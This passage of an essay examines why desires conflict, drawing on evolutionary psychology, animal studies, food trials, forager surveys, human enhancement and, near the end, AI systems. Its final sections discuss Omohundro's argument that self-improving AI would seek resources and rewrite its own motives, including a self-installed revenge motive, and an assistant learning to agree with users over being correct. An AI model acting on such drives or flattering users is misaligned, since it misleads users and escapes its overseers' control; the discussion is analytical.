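Stanovich divides the mind into two kinds of process. System 1 is many processes that run automatically when something triggers them. System 2 lets people imagine situations without confusing them with reality, so they can ask whether they should have the goals they have. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he says that System 1 includes both evolved modules and rules that people have practised until they became automatic, so the two systems don't correspond to inherited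 and learned desires. He adds that System 1's responses are rational in the great majority of cases.

He also thinks that some learned goals fail to serve the person who has them. Ideas that spread between people, which he calls memes after Dawkins, are replicators too, and an idea may spread because it is good at spreading rather than because it benefits anyone. He therefore thinks people should examine the goals they acquired from others as well as those they inherited. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* raises the further problem that a person's own goals may be bad for her, as when an addict wants to keep taking a drug.

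Some of Stanovich's conflicts are between a person's goals and the spread of their genes, not between two desires in the same person. According to Prospect's *What drives the human*, one of his examples is contraception, which lets people pursue their own goal of pleasure while hindering the spread of their genes. But a couple who use contraception may not want children, in which case neither partner has a desire that conflicts with the choice. The desire for sexual pleasure is itself inherited. A dieter who wants chocolate does have competing motives, although eating more of it may no longer help spread her genes either.

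### Tribal instincts added to older ones

The environmental scientist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd think people inherited two sets of social motives that evolved at different times. The older set favours oneself, one's family and one's friends. The newer set, which they call the tribal social instincts, favours a larger group that includes distant relatives and strangers. In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005, quoted in Petzold's *Summer Reading*, 2006), they say the newer motives did not eliminate the older ones, so conflict is part of human social life. One of their examples is parents who send their children to war with painfully mixed emotions.

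*Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) explains how the newer motives could have evolved. Groups with customs that help their members cooperate tend to replace groups without them. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, for example, the Nuer of southern Sudan expanded into Dinka territory because their marriage customs kept their tribes larger, so they could raise larger fighting forces. Many of the defeated Dinka joined Nuer tribes.

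Newcomers like these bring their genes with them, which makes it hard for groups to stay genetically different. Suppose 90 per cent of one village and 10 per cent of another have a gene for helpfulness, and a tenth of each village moves to the other every generation. After ten generations, the difference has fallen from 80 percentage points to less than 9. A difference in customs can last much longer, because newcomers often adopt the majority's customs and their neighbours may punish them if they don't.

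On this account, customs then changed which genes were useful. Once groups punished people who broke the rules, people who felt shame and easily learned the rules did better. Their descendants could live under more demanding rules, which favoured such people further. Richerson and colleagues compare the result to a theory of language in which children inherit general principles and learn the details of their own language. Similarly, people inherit a readiness to belong to a tribe, and their culture teaches them who belongs to it and what its members owe one another.

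This is close to the argument from separate desires, because selection added new motives without removing old ones that conflicted with them. But it doesn't suggest selection was too weak to remove the older motives, since a parent who stopped favouring her own children would probably have left fewer descendants, however loyal she was to the tribe.

The evidence for tribal instincts is indirect. Richerson and colleagues point out that armies dress recruits alike and divide them into small groups that eat together, as if large institutions had to imitate small tribes to win people's loyalty. That fits their theory, but people might also learn to trust those they eat with. They acknowledge that their emphasis on cultural group selection is controversial and that researchers know little about how much of this psychology is innate. Richerson and Boyd go too far when they say that most other animals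 escape the distress of conflicting motives. A hungry, frightened deer has competing motives too, though it isn't torn between its tribe and its family.

### Hunger against a fast

All these accounts agree that the fasting woman inherited her hunger. They differ over the wish that opposes it.

| Account | What she inherits besides hunger | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate desires | Desires for company and approval | That her group fasts, and when |
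| Stanovich | A capacity to examine her own goals | The wish to fast, which she may or may not endorse when she thinks about it |
| Richerson and colleagues | Shame, and a readiness to adopt her group's rules | The rule itself, and who belongs to her group |
| A few basic needs and general learning | A general ability to learn | The value of approval, and the wish to fast |

Stanovich's account allows for more than one kind of conflict here. If the woman has fasted every year since childhood, keeping the fast may have become automatic, in which case both sides of the conflict belong to System 1. If she decides on reflection that the custom benefits no one, she may regard both the hunger and the wish to fast as obstacles to her own goals.

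Richerson and Henrich (2012), in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, suggest why people might come to value a rule for its own sake instead of obeying it only when that benefits them. One possibility is that valuing the rule counteracts impatience. Suppose a woman is fasting, and eating some bread would bring her 5 units of benefit now but do 8 units of harm to her reputation later. If she counts later harm at half its value, the 8 feels like 4, so she eats and ends up 3 units worse off. If she has also learned to dislike breaking the fast, and this dislike adds 2, then the harm feels like 6 and she doesn't eat. She avoids the loss, but she is torn because she still wants the bread. Making her more patient would also have solved the problem, but Richerson and Henrich note that many animals are impatient and that impatience may be useful in other ways.

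The last row of the table is the most damaging to the argument from separate desires. If the woman learned everything that opposes her hunger, there were never two inherited desires for selection to reconcile. An evolutionary account would only have to explain why she can't switch off her hunger after deciding not to eat. That is easy, since people who could ignore hunger whenever they had a reason to might sometimes have starved.

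### What would settle the question

Evidence that many societies fast isn't enough to show that the motives behind fasting are inherited. People everywhere use fire, probably because it is useful and easy to learn about, and fasting could have spread from one society to another. Differences between societies don't refute inherited motives either, because the same inherited mechanism can produce different behavior in different conditions. A pattern that supporters of inherited motives predicted in advance would help. *The modular mind and psychiatry* cites findings that people care more about a mate's looks where infectious disease is common, as expected if looks are a sign of health. But such places also differ from others in wealth and history, which may explain the findings instead. For fasting, researchers could test whether people find it easier to keep a demanding rule that marks membership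 of a group than an equally demanding private rule, such as a diet. If tribal instincts exist, this should be true even in societies without religious fasts.

In experiments with economic games, behaviour varies hugely across societies, but Richerson and Henrich report that no society behaved as purely selfish calculation would predict. This is consistent with inherited social motives, but also with every society teaching its members to cooperate in its own way.

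Studies of children could separate these possibilities better. In experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, children who had watched someone give to strangers became more generous, and were still more generous months later. Watching worked better than being told to give. Children also learn to like a food by watching others enjoy it. These results show that children learn such motives easily, but not that they inherit a special readiness to do so. Defenders of the inherited view would have to show that children adopt rules before they could have discovered that obedience benefits them, and more readily than they learn other things of similar difficulty. If children wanted to follow a rule only after rewards and punishments had taught them to, general learning would be the better explanation.

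Chimpanzees raised in human homes learn many human behaviours but never become full members of a human community, so Richerson and colleagues conclude that some of the difference between the two species must be innate. The innate part could still be mostly language and a better general ability to learn.

Twin studies are easy to misread because they estimate how much of the difference between people comes from genetic differences, while Cosmides and Tooby expect complex adaptations to be nearly the same in everyone. A twin study of how many legs people have would find little genetic influence, since most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness, even though legs develop without learning. Conversely, identical twins might be similarly strict about fasting because both are generally conscientious, without having inherited anything specific to fasting.

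Better evidence would come from genetic variants that change one motive but have little effect on others. Researchers have found some for hunger. Leptin is a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored. Children with rare mutations that prevent them from making it are intensely hungry, and leptin injections reduce their appetite. No comparable variant is known for the wish to follow a group's rules. That is only weak evidence that the wish isn't inherited, because hundreds of genes might each contribute a little to it.

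## Do desires conflict more in environments unlike the ancestral one?

The explanations of internal conflict disagree about whether new situations should produce more of it. A student who wants to sleep but also wants to keep reading messages on her phone is in a new situation, whereas people could have been torn between eating bread and keeping a fast three thousand years ago.

In the table, "mismatch" stands for the argument from separate desires.

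| Explanation | Where conflict should be common | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Choices unlike those our ancestors usually faced | People are just as torn over choices that their ancestors often faced |
| Best design under limits | Old and new choices alike, wherever a limit such as poor information matters | Conflict nearly disappears when people live much as their ancestors did |
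| Genes with different interests | Choices that affect relatives on only one side of the family | People are no more torn over half-siblings than over full siblings |

These predictions are about how often desires conflict. The mismatch explanation allows for some conflict in ancestral conditions, as with the hungry forager and the lion. A few such conflicts would refute only the stronger claim that desires never conflict without new conditions.

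### Conflicts in which nothing is new

Charles Darwin describes a clash between two old urges in *The Descent of Man* (1871). At migration time, swallows become restless and noisy and gather in flocks, but some still have young in the nest. Darwin thought that a mother's urge to care for her young is probably stronger while she is feeding them, but that the urge to migrate is more persistent. At a moment when she can't see the nestlings, she flies away and leaves them to die. He added that she would feel an agony of remorse on arriving if she were mentally able to keep picturing them.

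Leaving may still be best for the mother's fitness. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying would give each of four late nestlings a 10 per cent chance of survival, or 0.4 surviving young on average. Staying would also cut the mother's chance of living until next summer from 50 per cent to 35. If another summer is worth four young to her, she would lose 0.6 young by staying and gain only 0.4. Two urges that take turns can therefore lead to the act that is better for her fitness. According to the design explanation, they do so better than some other design would, but the example doesn't show this.

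The swallow's choice between her young and herself does not support Haig's genetic explanation. Any gene in the mother has a one in two chance of being in each of her chicks, whichever of her parents it came from. Her maternal and paternal genes gain equally from her care, so the theory predicts no conflict between them here.

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions, studied what animals do when two urges are balanced. His classic paper on the subject, written with Jan van Iersel in 1948 (von Hippel, 2010, *Tinbergen's legacy in Behaviour*), concerns the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males defend territories. A male attacks rivals inside his territory and flees from them outside it. At the boundary, where the two urges are about equal, he may stand on his head and dig in the sand as if he were starting a nest. Tinbergen called such acts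 displacement activities because they seem to belong to neither of the conflicting urges. He also watched wild herring gulls tear up grass during boundary disputes.

Digging might be a by-product of attack and flight inhibiting each other, which may leave neither strong enough to suppress a third urge. Falk (1977), in *The origin and functions of adjunctive behavior*, suggested instead that displacement activities are useful because they stabilise behaviour when the urge to escape is about as strong as the urge to do something else. A stickleback that fled whenever fear was briefly stronger could lose his territory, but if he digs for a few seconds instead, he is still there when his rival retreats.

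If Falk is right, the behaviour supports the design explanation, but a useless by-product could look exactly the same at the boundary. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out whether males that dig keep their territories more often than equally strong males that don't. (Digging may also work as a threat, in which case it isn't as irrelevant to the fight as it looks.)

The psychologist Neal Miller made animals want and fear the same place. According to the encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, he trained hungry rats to run down a short alley to food, then gave them an electric shock when they reached it. On later trials, the rats tended to go part of the way and stop. The stronger the shock was, the further from the food they stopped.

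Miller explained this in 1944 by proposing that the urges to approach and to avoid both grow as the animal gets nearer, but that avoidance grows more steeply. Suppose that *d* feet from the food, the urge to approach has strength 10 − *d* and the urge to avoid has strength 14 − 2*d*. Six feet away, the urges are 4 and 2, so the rat goes forward. Two feet away, they are 8 and 10, so it retreats. It settles at four feet, where both are 6. If a stronger shock raises avoidance to 16 − 2*d*, the rat settles at six feet.

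A rat halfway between two equally attractive foods would not get stuck like this, because a small step towards either food would make that food more attractive than the other. In the wild, stopping short of a dangerous goal could be useful, because an animal that waits within sight of food may see a predator leave. Miller's rats could learn nothing about the shock by waiting.

Captive animals are weaker evidence about ancestral conditions than wild ones. Animals have long had to seek food in dangerous places, but a wild rat doesn't face an electrified alley and could look for food elsewhere. Fish in a small tank may also meet at a boundary more often than fish in a stream, where the loser can swim away. Such experiments show what happens when an experimenter makes old urges conflict, but little about how often they conflict in nature. Observations in the wild are harder to interpret, because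 nobody controlled the conditions Darwin described, and he could only infer the swallow's urges from her behavior.

### What the food trials measured

The best-controlled evidence about new conditions concerns food. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made from extracts of other foods, usually with additives, and include many breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced breads. Kevin Hall and colleagues published the first randomised trial of a diet made mostly of them in 2019. Twenty adults spent four weeks on a hospital research ward, two on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, and ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* reports that the researchers had matched the two diets for total calories, fibre, sugar and several other features, and that participants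 rated them equally pleasant and familiar, which makes the difference surprising.

Later trials have produced mixed results. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* describes a small Japanese trial with an even larger difference in intake. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) compared two diets that both followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* summarises a trial by Preston and colleagues that found no significant difference in intake.

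| Trial | Participants | Time on each diet | Extra daily intake on ultra-processed food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20 adults | 2 weeks | 508 kcal |
| Japanese trial | 9 men with overweight or obesity | 1 week | 814 kcal |
| Dicken and colleagues | 55 adults with overweight or obesity, 50 of them in the main analysis | 8 weeks | 327 kcal |
| Preston and colleagues | 43 men | 3 weeks | No significant difference |

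The Japanese men knew which diet they were on, and the two diets also differed in fibre. Preston and colleagues divided their participants into groups with adequate or excess calories, so their trial was a weaker test of how much people choose to eat. The figure of 327 kcal comes from food diaries, which only about two thirds of the 50 participants completed. Weight loss is better evidence, and the participants lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one.

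People may eat more calories without wanting food more. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of Hall's data, found that people on the unprocessed diet filled their plates with fruit and vegetables. Their meals weighed 57 per cent more than the ultra-processed meals but averaged 719 kcal compared with 830, or about 1.1 kcal per gram compared with 2.0.

*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two almost entirely ultra-processed diets that differed in how fast people could eat them, and found that eating speed also affects how much energy people take in. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults ate 196 kcal a day less when their ultra-processed food contained more protein, though they still consumed more energy than they used. However,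 *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* argues that such foods generally arouse a stronger urge to eat because they often contain so much salt, sugar and fat.

Even if modern food strengthens the desire to eat, overeating is not evidence of conflicting desires. People can overeat without any inner struggle, like the man who wanted nothing but sugar. Conflict can also occur without overeating. A woman trying to lose weight may hesitate over a fourth biscuit and put it back, and a trial that only counted calories would not detect her conflict. Hall's participants had no instructions to eat less, so many of them may have eaten the extra 500 kcal happily, which would be a case of mismatch without conflict.

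Most of these trials record food eaten, weight, hunger or hormones. *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods*, for example, tracked people's ratings of hunger and fullness before breakfast. Dicken and colleagues came closer to measuring conflict, because they also asked participants how well they could control their cravings. Their scores rose by about 24 points on the minimally processed diet and 12 on the ultra-processed one. Participants also found a favourite food easier to resist after the minimally processed diet.

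This finding fits the mismatch explanation, but it was one of many secondary results, and participants could see which kind of food they were eating. Cravings also became easier to control on the ultra-processed diet, perhaps because the researchers supplied all the meals. Both diets were unlike ancestral ones. Even a minimally processed diet in England includes farmed vegetables that early humans didn't have, and the participants had their food delivered and didn't need to find it.

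### How often people feel torn

Hofmann and colleagues' survey of everyday desires measured conflict directly. Seven times a day, 205 people living in or near Würzburg, Germany, reported whether they had wanted anything in the last half hour and, if so, how much the desire conflicted with another personal goal, on a scale from 0 to 4.

About 47 per cent of the desires conflicted with another goal at least mildly, but only 20 per cent conflicted "quite" or "highly". Strong desires were no more likely to cause conflict than weak ones. People acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist and 70 per cent of those they didn't. These figures measure competition between motives. They can't show how many choices were inconsistent, because someone who gives in to a desire may have changed her mind for a good reason.

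*What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), a second paper from the same survey, separates the desires by type. Desires for new objects conflict only slightly more than older desires. Weighted by how often people reported them, desires for media, tobacco, coffee, alcohol and spending have an average conflict of 1.17, compared with 1.05 for eating, sleep, soft drinks and water, leisure, social contact, hygiene and sex. (Without leisure, which is harder to call old, the second average falls to 0.94.) The gap should be wider if new objects of desire were the main source of conflict. The differences within each group are far larger. Among the older desires, for example, conflict averages 1.69 for sleep and 0.37 for soft drinks and water.

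An old desire, such as the desire to rest, can conflict with a goal our ancestors didn't have, such as passing exams. Hofmann and colleagues also asked which goals the desires had interfered with. Using time well made up 29 per cent of these goals, achievement 28 per cent and health 23 per cent. Academic achievement was the most common single goal, at about a fifth of the total. Conflict was also higher at work (averaging 1.58) than outdoors (1.08).

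Supporters of mismatch can therefore count most of the conflicts over sleep as new, although foragers also had things to do when they were tired. Nearly three quarters of the survey's participants were university students, who may have more deadlines and more guilt about leisure than most people. None were foragers, so the conflict rate of 47 per cent in a modern city does not show whether the rate in an ancestral camp was 5 or 60 per cent.

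The survey is also a weak test of the genetic explanation. Its list of conflicting goals had no entry for helping a relative. People could write in their own goals, and only 38 of the 7,573 goals fell outside the listed kinds, so family obligations do not seem to have been a major source of conflict. But some may have been recorded under "moral integrity", and the average participant was 25, an age when many people in Germany don't yet have children or parents who need care.

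Wenzel et al. discuss the survey's finding that people with more self-control report fewer conflicts, which later research has taken up. That finding comes from comparing people within one kind of society, so it doesn't show whether the figure of 47 per cent holds elsewhere. No similar survey of foragers seems to exist.

### One stock cube today or five tomorrow

Researchers have compared the choices of foragers with those of people in towns, but mostly to measure patience. In *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions*, Salali and Migliano (2015) studied the Mbendjele BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in the Republic of Congo. They offered 186 adults a choice between one stock cube today and five tomorrow. The cubes flavour food, and the Mbendjele value them highly.

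About 81 per cent of adults in two forest camps chose to take the single cube that day, compared with 45 per cent in a Mbendjele camp in a logging town and 41 per cent of neighbouring farmers. People in the logging town bought most of their food and worked for wages more often than those in the forest.

So people were less impatient where conditions were newer. Impatience is not the same as internal conflict, so this doesn't count against mismatch. The Mbendjele in the forest share food on demand and don't store it. A woman who expects her neighbours to ask for four of her five cubes gains nothing by waiting. She would also be right to take one cube today if she thought the chance of getting the five tomorrow was below 20 per cent. *Cross-country relationships between life expectancy, intertemporal choice and age at first birth* notes that researchers often explain a preference for immediate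 rewards as a sensible response to an uncertain future. The woman may take the cube without any struggle. Someone in town who has learned to wait may feel much more torn, because she still wants the cube today.

To detect a change of mind over time, the researchers would have needed to add a second choice, such as one cube in 30 days or five in 31. Someone who takes one cube today but would wait for five in the second choice shows the kind of reversal that the blackbird model was meant to explain.

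It is also unclear what made people in the logging town more patient. They lived in a larger, more settled group, shared less and had more paid work, and Salali and Migliano say they can't separate these influences. Patient people may also have been more likely to move there. *Social ties in the Congo Basin* treats staying near a market town as a choice, and links it to more patience, greater inequality and less knowledge of plants. Salali and Migliano doubt that self-selection is the whole explanation, because foragers in other countries also tend to be less patient than their neighbours. That is reasonable for foragers in general, but it doesn't rule out self-selection in this town.

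Other local events can also affect patience. *A History of Violence* (2015), a field experiment in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo, found that people who had directly experienced violence chose smaller, immediate rewards more often. The difference shrank when participants had to wait between hearing about the choice and making it. Because the wait changed people's choices, this result is closer to evidence of internal conflict, though it doesn't involve markets or new foods. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* found large differences in patience among participants in Hunan in China, St. Louis in the United States and the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya. Because so many things influence patience, comparing two places can't isolate the effect of novelty.

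### A study that could separate the explanations

The swallow, gull and stickleback cases support the prediction that desires also conflict in ancestral environments, which is consistent with every explanation in the table. Nobody has yet tested whether people's desires conflict more in new environments, because the food trials mostly measured eating and the forager studies measured patience. There is also no good test of whether people are especially torn over relatives on one side of the family.

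Salali and Migliano suggest following individuals as they move from forest camps to towns. Researchers could combine this with the method of Hofmann and colleagues, asking the same people several times a day what they want and how torn they feel, first in the forest and then in town. Some participants would need to move from town to forest, so that researchers could separate the effect of moving from the effect of town life. Judges who hadn't seen the answers could rate how closely each choice resembled one that foragers often face. Offering the same pairs of goods repeatedly would show whether people also chose inconsistently, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as the grey jays did.

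If people felt torn over 10 per cent of their desires in the forest and 45 per cent in town, and most of the increase came from choices that the judges rated as new, that would be strong evidence for mismatch. If the figures were 40 and 45 per cent, new conditions would explain little of the conflict.

A high rate of conflict in the forest wouldn't establish the design explanation, because selection may have been too weak to remove old conflicts. Researchers would also have to show that the conflict does some good. If Samuelson and Swinkels's theory is right, for instance, foragers who find visible meat hardest to refuse should come through lean seasons in better condition than those who can easily resist it.

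The important comparison for the genetic explanation is between half-siblings and full siblings who grew up in the same household. The explanation predicts that people will be more torn over helping half-siblings, both in the forest and in town. Even if they are, they might be hesitating for social reasons, such as a stepfather's claims on the family's food.

The study would also have to record how many options people had each time. A town offers more options than a forest camp, and that alone might make people have conflicting desires more often, even if all the options existed in the ancestral environment.

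## What the argument implies for minds that are altered or designed

Natural selection shaped almost all the minds discussed so far. But people can change a mind on purpose, for example with a drug, and engineers can write a decision-making program line by line or train one on examples. How much conflict to expect in these minds depends on how much of the argument from separate desires still applies to them.

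That argument relies on natural selection responding only to past conditions, producing proxy desires, acting weakly against many conflicts, and working by small changes to existing designs.

| Feature of natural selection | Altering a person | Writing a program | Training a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to past conditions | No, but the rest of the person's mind still reflects them | No, engineers can plan for conditions that have never occurred | Partly, since training rewards behaviour only in the cases it includes |
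| Produces proxies | The person's old proxy desires remain | Only if engineers score something easy to measure in place of what they want | Usually, because a score rarely captures everything the designers want |
| Acts weakly against many conflicts | No, a doctor can treat a conflict that hardly affects fitness | No, if engineers notice the conflict | Yes, where the conflict hardly affects the training score |
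| Makes small changes to existing designs | Yes | No, engineers can start again | Yes, but training can change every part at once |

Engineers who write a program have the best chance of avoiding conflict, because they can give a delivery robot a single formula for comparing routes. They can still create a conflict by accident. If one team writes a rule for saving the battery and another writes one for arriving on time, the robot may keep turning back towards its charger and setting off again, like the animal that wasted its day walking between food and water.

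### Removing a conflict from a person

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest in *The Wisdom of Nature* that before altering a person, we should ask why evolution has not already made the change if it would be an improvement. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. An improvement here means only that some part of the person would work better than normal, which isn't always good for the person. Few people would benefit from sweating more, for example. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) connect the question to a common intuition that medical treatment is acceptable but enhancement is morally suspect.

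Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution hasn't already made a proposed improvement. The trade-offs may have changed since the trait evolved, people may value something other than fitness, or evolution may have been unable to produce the change. If none of these applies, they think the change will probably fail or do some hidden harm.

In rich countries, obesity and diabetes are now greater dangers than hunger, and this change in trade-offs could justify weakening a dieter's craving for sugar. Drugs such as semaglutide already reduce appetite, and many people who take them report thinking less about food.

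Changing a person's desires doesn't always reduce internal conflict. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that an aversion to unhealthy food might be safer and more effective than a weaker appetite. Someone who kept a strong appetite and gained this aversion might eat well, but she would feel conflicting desires more often than before.

Exercise raises the same issue. Most people no longer have to exert themselves to get food, so they have to motivate themselves to exercise, which many find difficult. If a city removed the lifts from its buildings, people would have no choice but to take the stairs. A drug that imitated the bodily effects of exercise would make laziness less harmful, so people would have less reason to resist it. A drug that strengthened willpower would get them to the gym, but they might still want to stay on the sofa.

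People may also want to remove a conflict that still serves fitness. A man may want his partner to be happy but feel jealous whenever she sees her friends. Bostrom and Sandberg list sexual jealousy among the emotions that may have been essential to reproductive success but make people unhappy. On their view, before he has his jealousy treated, he should be able to say how losing it might reduce his fitness, perhaps because his partner would be more likely to leave him, and he should be willing to accept that. If he can't think of any such effect, he should worry that the treatment does something nobody has understood.

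What is good for society can also differ from what increased an individual's fitness. A drug that made people more compassionate might settle many conflicts between mercy and revenge. Bostrom and Sandberg think that extra compassion probably reduced an individual's fitness in the past, because a compassionate person could not credibly threaten savage retaliation and might spare an enemy who later returned, though both effects could be good for everyone else.

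Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. Removing it altogether would probably have increased fitness. A surgeon can do this in one operation, but selection could not shrink the appendix gradually, because a smaller one is more likely to become infected.

The earlier example of an appetite of strength 10 and an aversion to overeating of strength 4 had the same structure. A doctor could try to weaken the appetite and remove the aversion at once, but the patient would end up much worse off if only one treatment worked. Even if both worked, the gain in fitness would be small. The main reason to take the risk would be that the patient disliked the struggle.

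Bostrom and Sandberg add that evolution has sometimes not had enough time, since even a helpful variant can take thousands of generations to spread. A doctor who could imitate such a variant's effect would not have to wait for it to spread.

All this assumes that someone knows why the conflict exists. Often there are several plausible explanations that can't all be right. Bostrom and Sandberg advise checking what each one implies and going ahead if they all favour the change. Weakening the craving for sugar passes this test fairly easily. Even if the craving evolved to correct people's poor judgement about famine, as Samuelson and Swinkels suggest, famine is now rare in rich countries. Removing the fear of snakes from someone who believes a swamp is safe is more dangerous. She would feel less torn, but if her belief is mistaken, she would lose the fear that protects her and be more likely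 to die.

Bostrom and Sandberg's question is most useful for choosing what to test and for guessing what side effects to look for. They don't offer it as a substitute for clinical trials.

### Systems that can rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that a program able to understand and change its own workings might remove its own inconsistencies. He reasoned that almost any goal requires space, time, matter and energy, so a system that wastes them does worse by its own standards. He called a tendency to waste them a vulnerability.

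Circular preferences are one kind of vulnerability. A driver who prefers city A to city B, B to C, and C to A could drive in a loop and end up where he started, with less fuel. According to a theorem from economics, a system with no such vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximized expected utility. A self-improving system would therefore have a reason to change itself to behave more like an expected utility maximizer.

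Omohundro thinks evolution makes animals rational only in situations that actually occur. He remembers a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and came back to do so every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, selection would have favoured birds that ignored them. (The bird seems to have had only one desire, to drive out a rival, so this was mismatch without internal conflict.)

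Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that competitors create pressure to fix only the irrational behaviour they are currently exploiting. A self-improving system would also consider vulnerabilities that nobody had exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

If an inconsistency affects a share *p* of a system's decisions and wastes an amount *L* each time, it wastes *npL* over *n* decisions. Removing it is worthwhile only if finding and correcting it uses less than that. If *p* is one in a million and *L* is 1 unit, a program that makes a billion decisions wastes 1,000 units, while a person who makes 100 decisions a day for 50 years wastes fewer than 2. So correcting the flaw might be worthwhile in the program even though selection would hardly affect it in people, and the correction would not have to wait for a mutation.

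The argument concerns inconsistent choice, so it gives no reason to expect competing motives to disappear. Omohundro imagines a program that wants to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh them. Suppose it has ten hours, and values *x* hours of chess and *y* hours of checkers at 2√*x* + √*y*. The best division is eight hours of chess and two of checkers, where another minute of either game would add the same value. A perfectly consistent system can therefore have evenly balanced motives and still have no trouble choosing.

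Omohundro describes a case in which a rational system might give itself a new motive that conflicts with its others. If revenge would use 4 units of the system's resources and recover nothing, attackers who know this have no reason to fear it. But if the system rewrites itself to value revenge at 5 units, and can prove it, they may leave it alone. If someone attacks anyway, the system will have motives both to save its resources and to take revenge. Omohundro credits the idea to Carl Shulman.

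Opposed sub-agents are harder to fit into the argument. Omohundro remarks that a system made of many parts is often irrational because two or more of its parts are each rational in their own way. An example from the theory of voting shows how this can happen. A household robot has three components, and each ranks three jobs:

- One ranks cleaning above cooking and cooking above charging.
- One ranks cooking above charging and charging above cleaning.
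- One ranks charging above cleaning and cleaning above cooking.

Each of the robot's three components ranks the jobs consistently, but if the robot follows the majority, it prefers cleaning to cooking, cooking to charging, and charging to cleaning. All three components would gain if it stopped switching between jobs. But they would disagree about which job it should settle on, and if they could block changes to the robot's program, it might never settle on one. Omohundro's argument works best for a system that already has one standard for judging its own waste.

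*AI prediction case study 5* objects more broadly that an inconsistent system won't necessarily be driven to become consistent. The theorem shows that other agents or the environment could exploit such a system in certain circumstances, but those circumstances may be rare, and real systems can only be approximately rational. Omohundro accepts this last point, and his paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) claims only that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

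Livnat and Pippenger found that the best system of limited size can contain conflicting agents, which seems to contradict Omohundro's argument. But they compare designs within a fixed limit, whereas Omohundro assumes that a system can find its flaws and has the resources to remove them. Both could be right, since a self-improving program with limited memory might examine every design that fits and choose one with conflicting agents.

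More memory would help only up to a point. A computer could easily store the table of 100,000 entries that was too big for the small brain in the earlier example. But a table for twenty needs instead of five would have 10²⁰ entries. Any program facing a problem of that size has to approximate, and the best approximation may have parts that favour different acts.

### What training shares with natural selection

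A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text from enormous numbers of examples, without engineers writing out its behaviour. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm scores the model's output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score. It repeats this a great many times.

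Like natural selection, training acts on behaviour. Two models that give the same answers in training get the same score, whatever happens inside them. A model could therefore learn two conflicting aims, and training would do little to remove the conflict as long as it rarely affected the score.

An assistant might learn both to give correct answers and to agree with its users. If users are right in 990 of every 1,000 training conversations, the two aims call for different answers in only 10. If users are wrong in 200 of every 1,000 conversations after the assistant's public release, the aims conflict twenty times as often, much as company and rest came to conflict more often for the woman who left the ancestral camp for the city.

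Training differs from evolution in important ways. Selection changes genes, which affect the brain only through a long process of development, whereas training changes the network itself. Training also calculates which way to change each weight, while mutations occur regardless of whether they help.

This could make some conflicts easier to remove. Let *a* be the strength of the appetite in the earlier example and *v* the strength of the aversion. The loss of fitness was

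0.001(*a* − *v* − 6)² + 0.00025*v*.

Selection got stuck at *a* = 10 and *v* = 4 because mutations changed one strength at a time. A training algorithm that minimized this loss would first weaken the aversion slightly. The appetite would then be a little too strong, so the algorithm would weaken that too, and both would keep shrinking. If each step equaled the slope of the loss, the aversion would disappear after about 32,000 steps.

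Without the second term, which represents the burden of maintaining the aversion, an appetite of 10 with an aversion of 4 would score as well as an appetite of 6 with none. Training would then have no slope to follow and would leave both the appetite and the aversion in place. In real training, each step uses only a sample of the data, so random variation can hide a very small benefit, as drift does in evolution. But many developers also shrink all the weights a little at every step, which would tend to reduce opposed pairs even if they did no harm.

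Feedback also comes much faster. A training algorithm can score an answer within seconds, while selection takes a generation to act on the effects of a desire. Designers can also look for problems in advance. If they suspect that the assistant agrees too readily, they can write thousands of conversations in which the user is wrong and train it on those.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks these differences make evolution a poor guide to training. He argues that evolution shaped the brain's reward and learning systems, and that each person's brain then learned from that person's own experience. In his view, training a network is much more like this learning than like evolution. People want sweet food and sex instead of maximum fitness, but he thinks this is little evidence about whether a trained model will want what its training rewarded. He also points out that modern people's brains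 developed in modern conditions, so they did not learn their behaviour in an ancestral environment and then move to a new one.

Pope's argument weakens any direct inference from human evolution to trained models. But people also acquire conflicts by learning. The man who drove to his old office had learned both the old route and the new one, and no inherited desire favoured either. If training resembles learning during a lifetime, we should compare models with people whose learned habits conflict.

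### Do models' preferences fit one ranking?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

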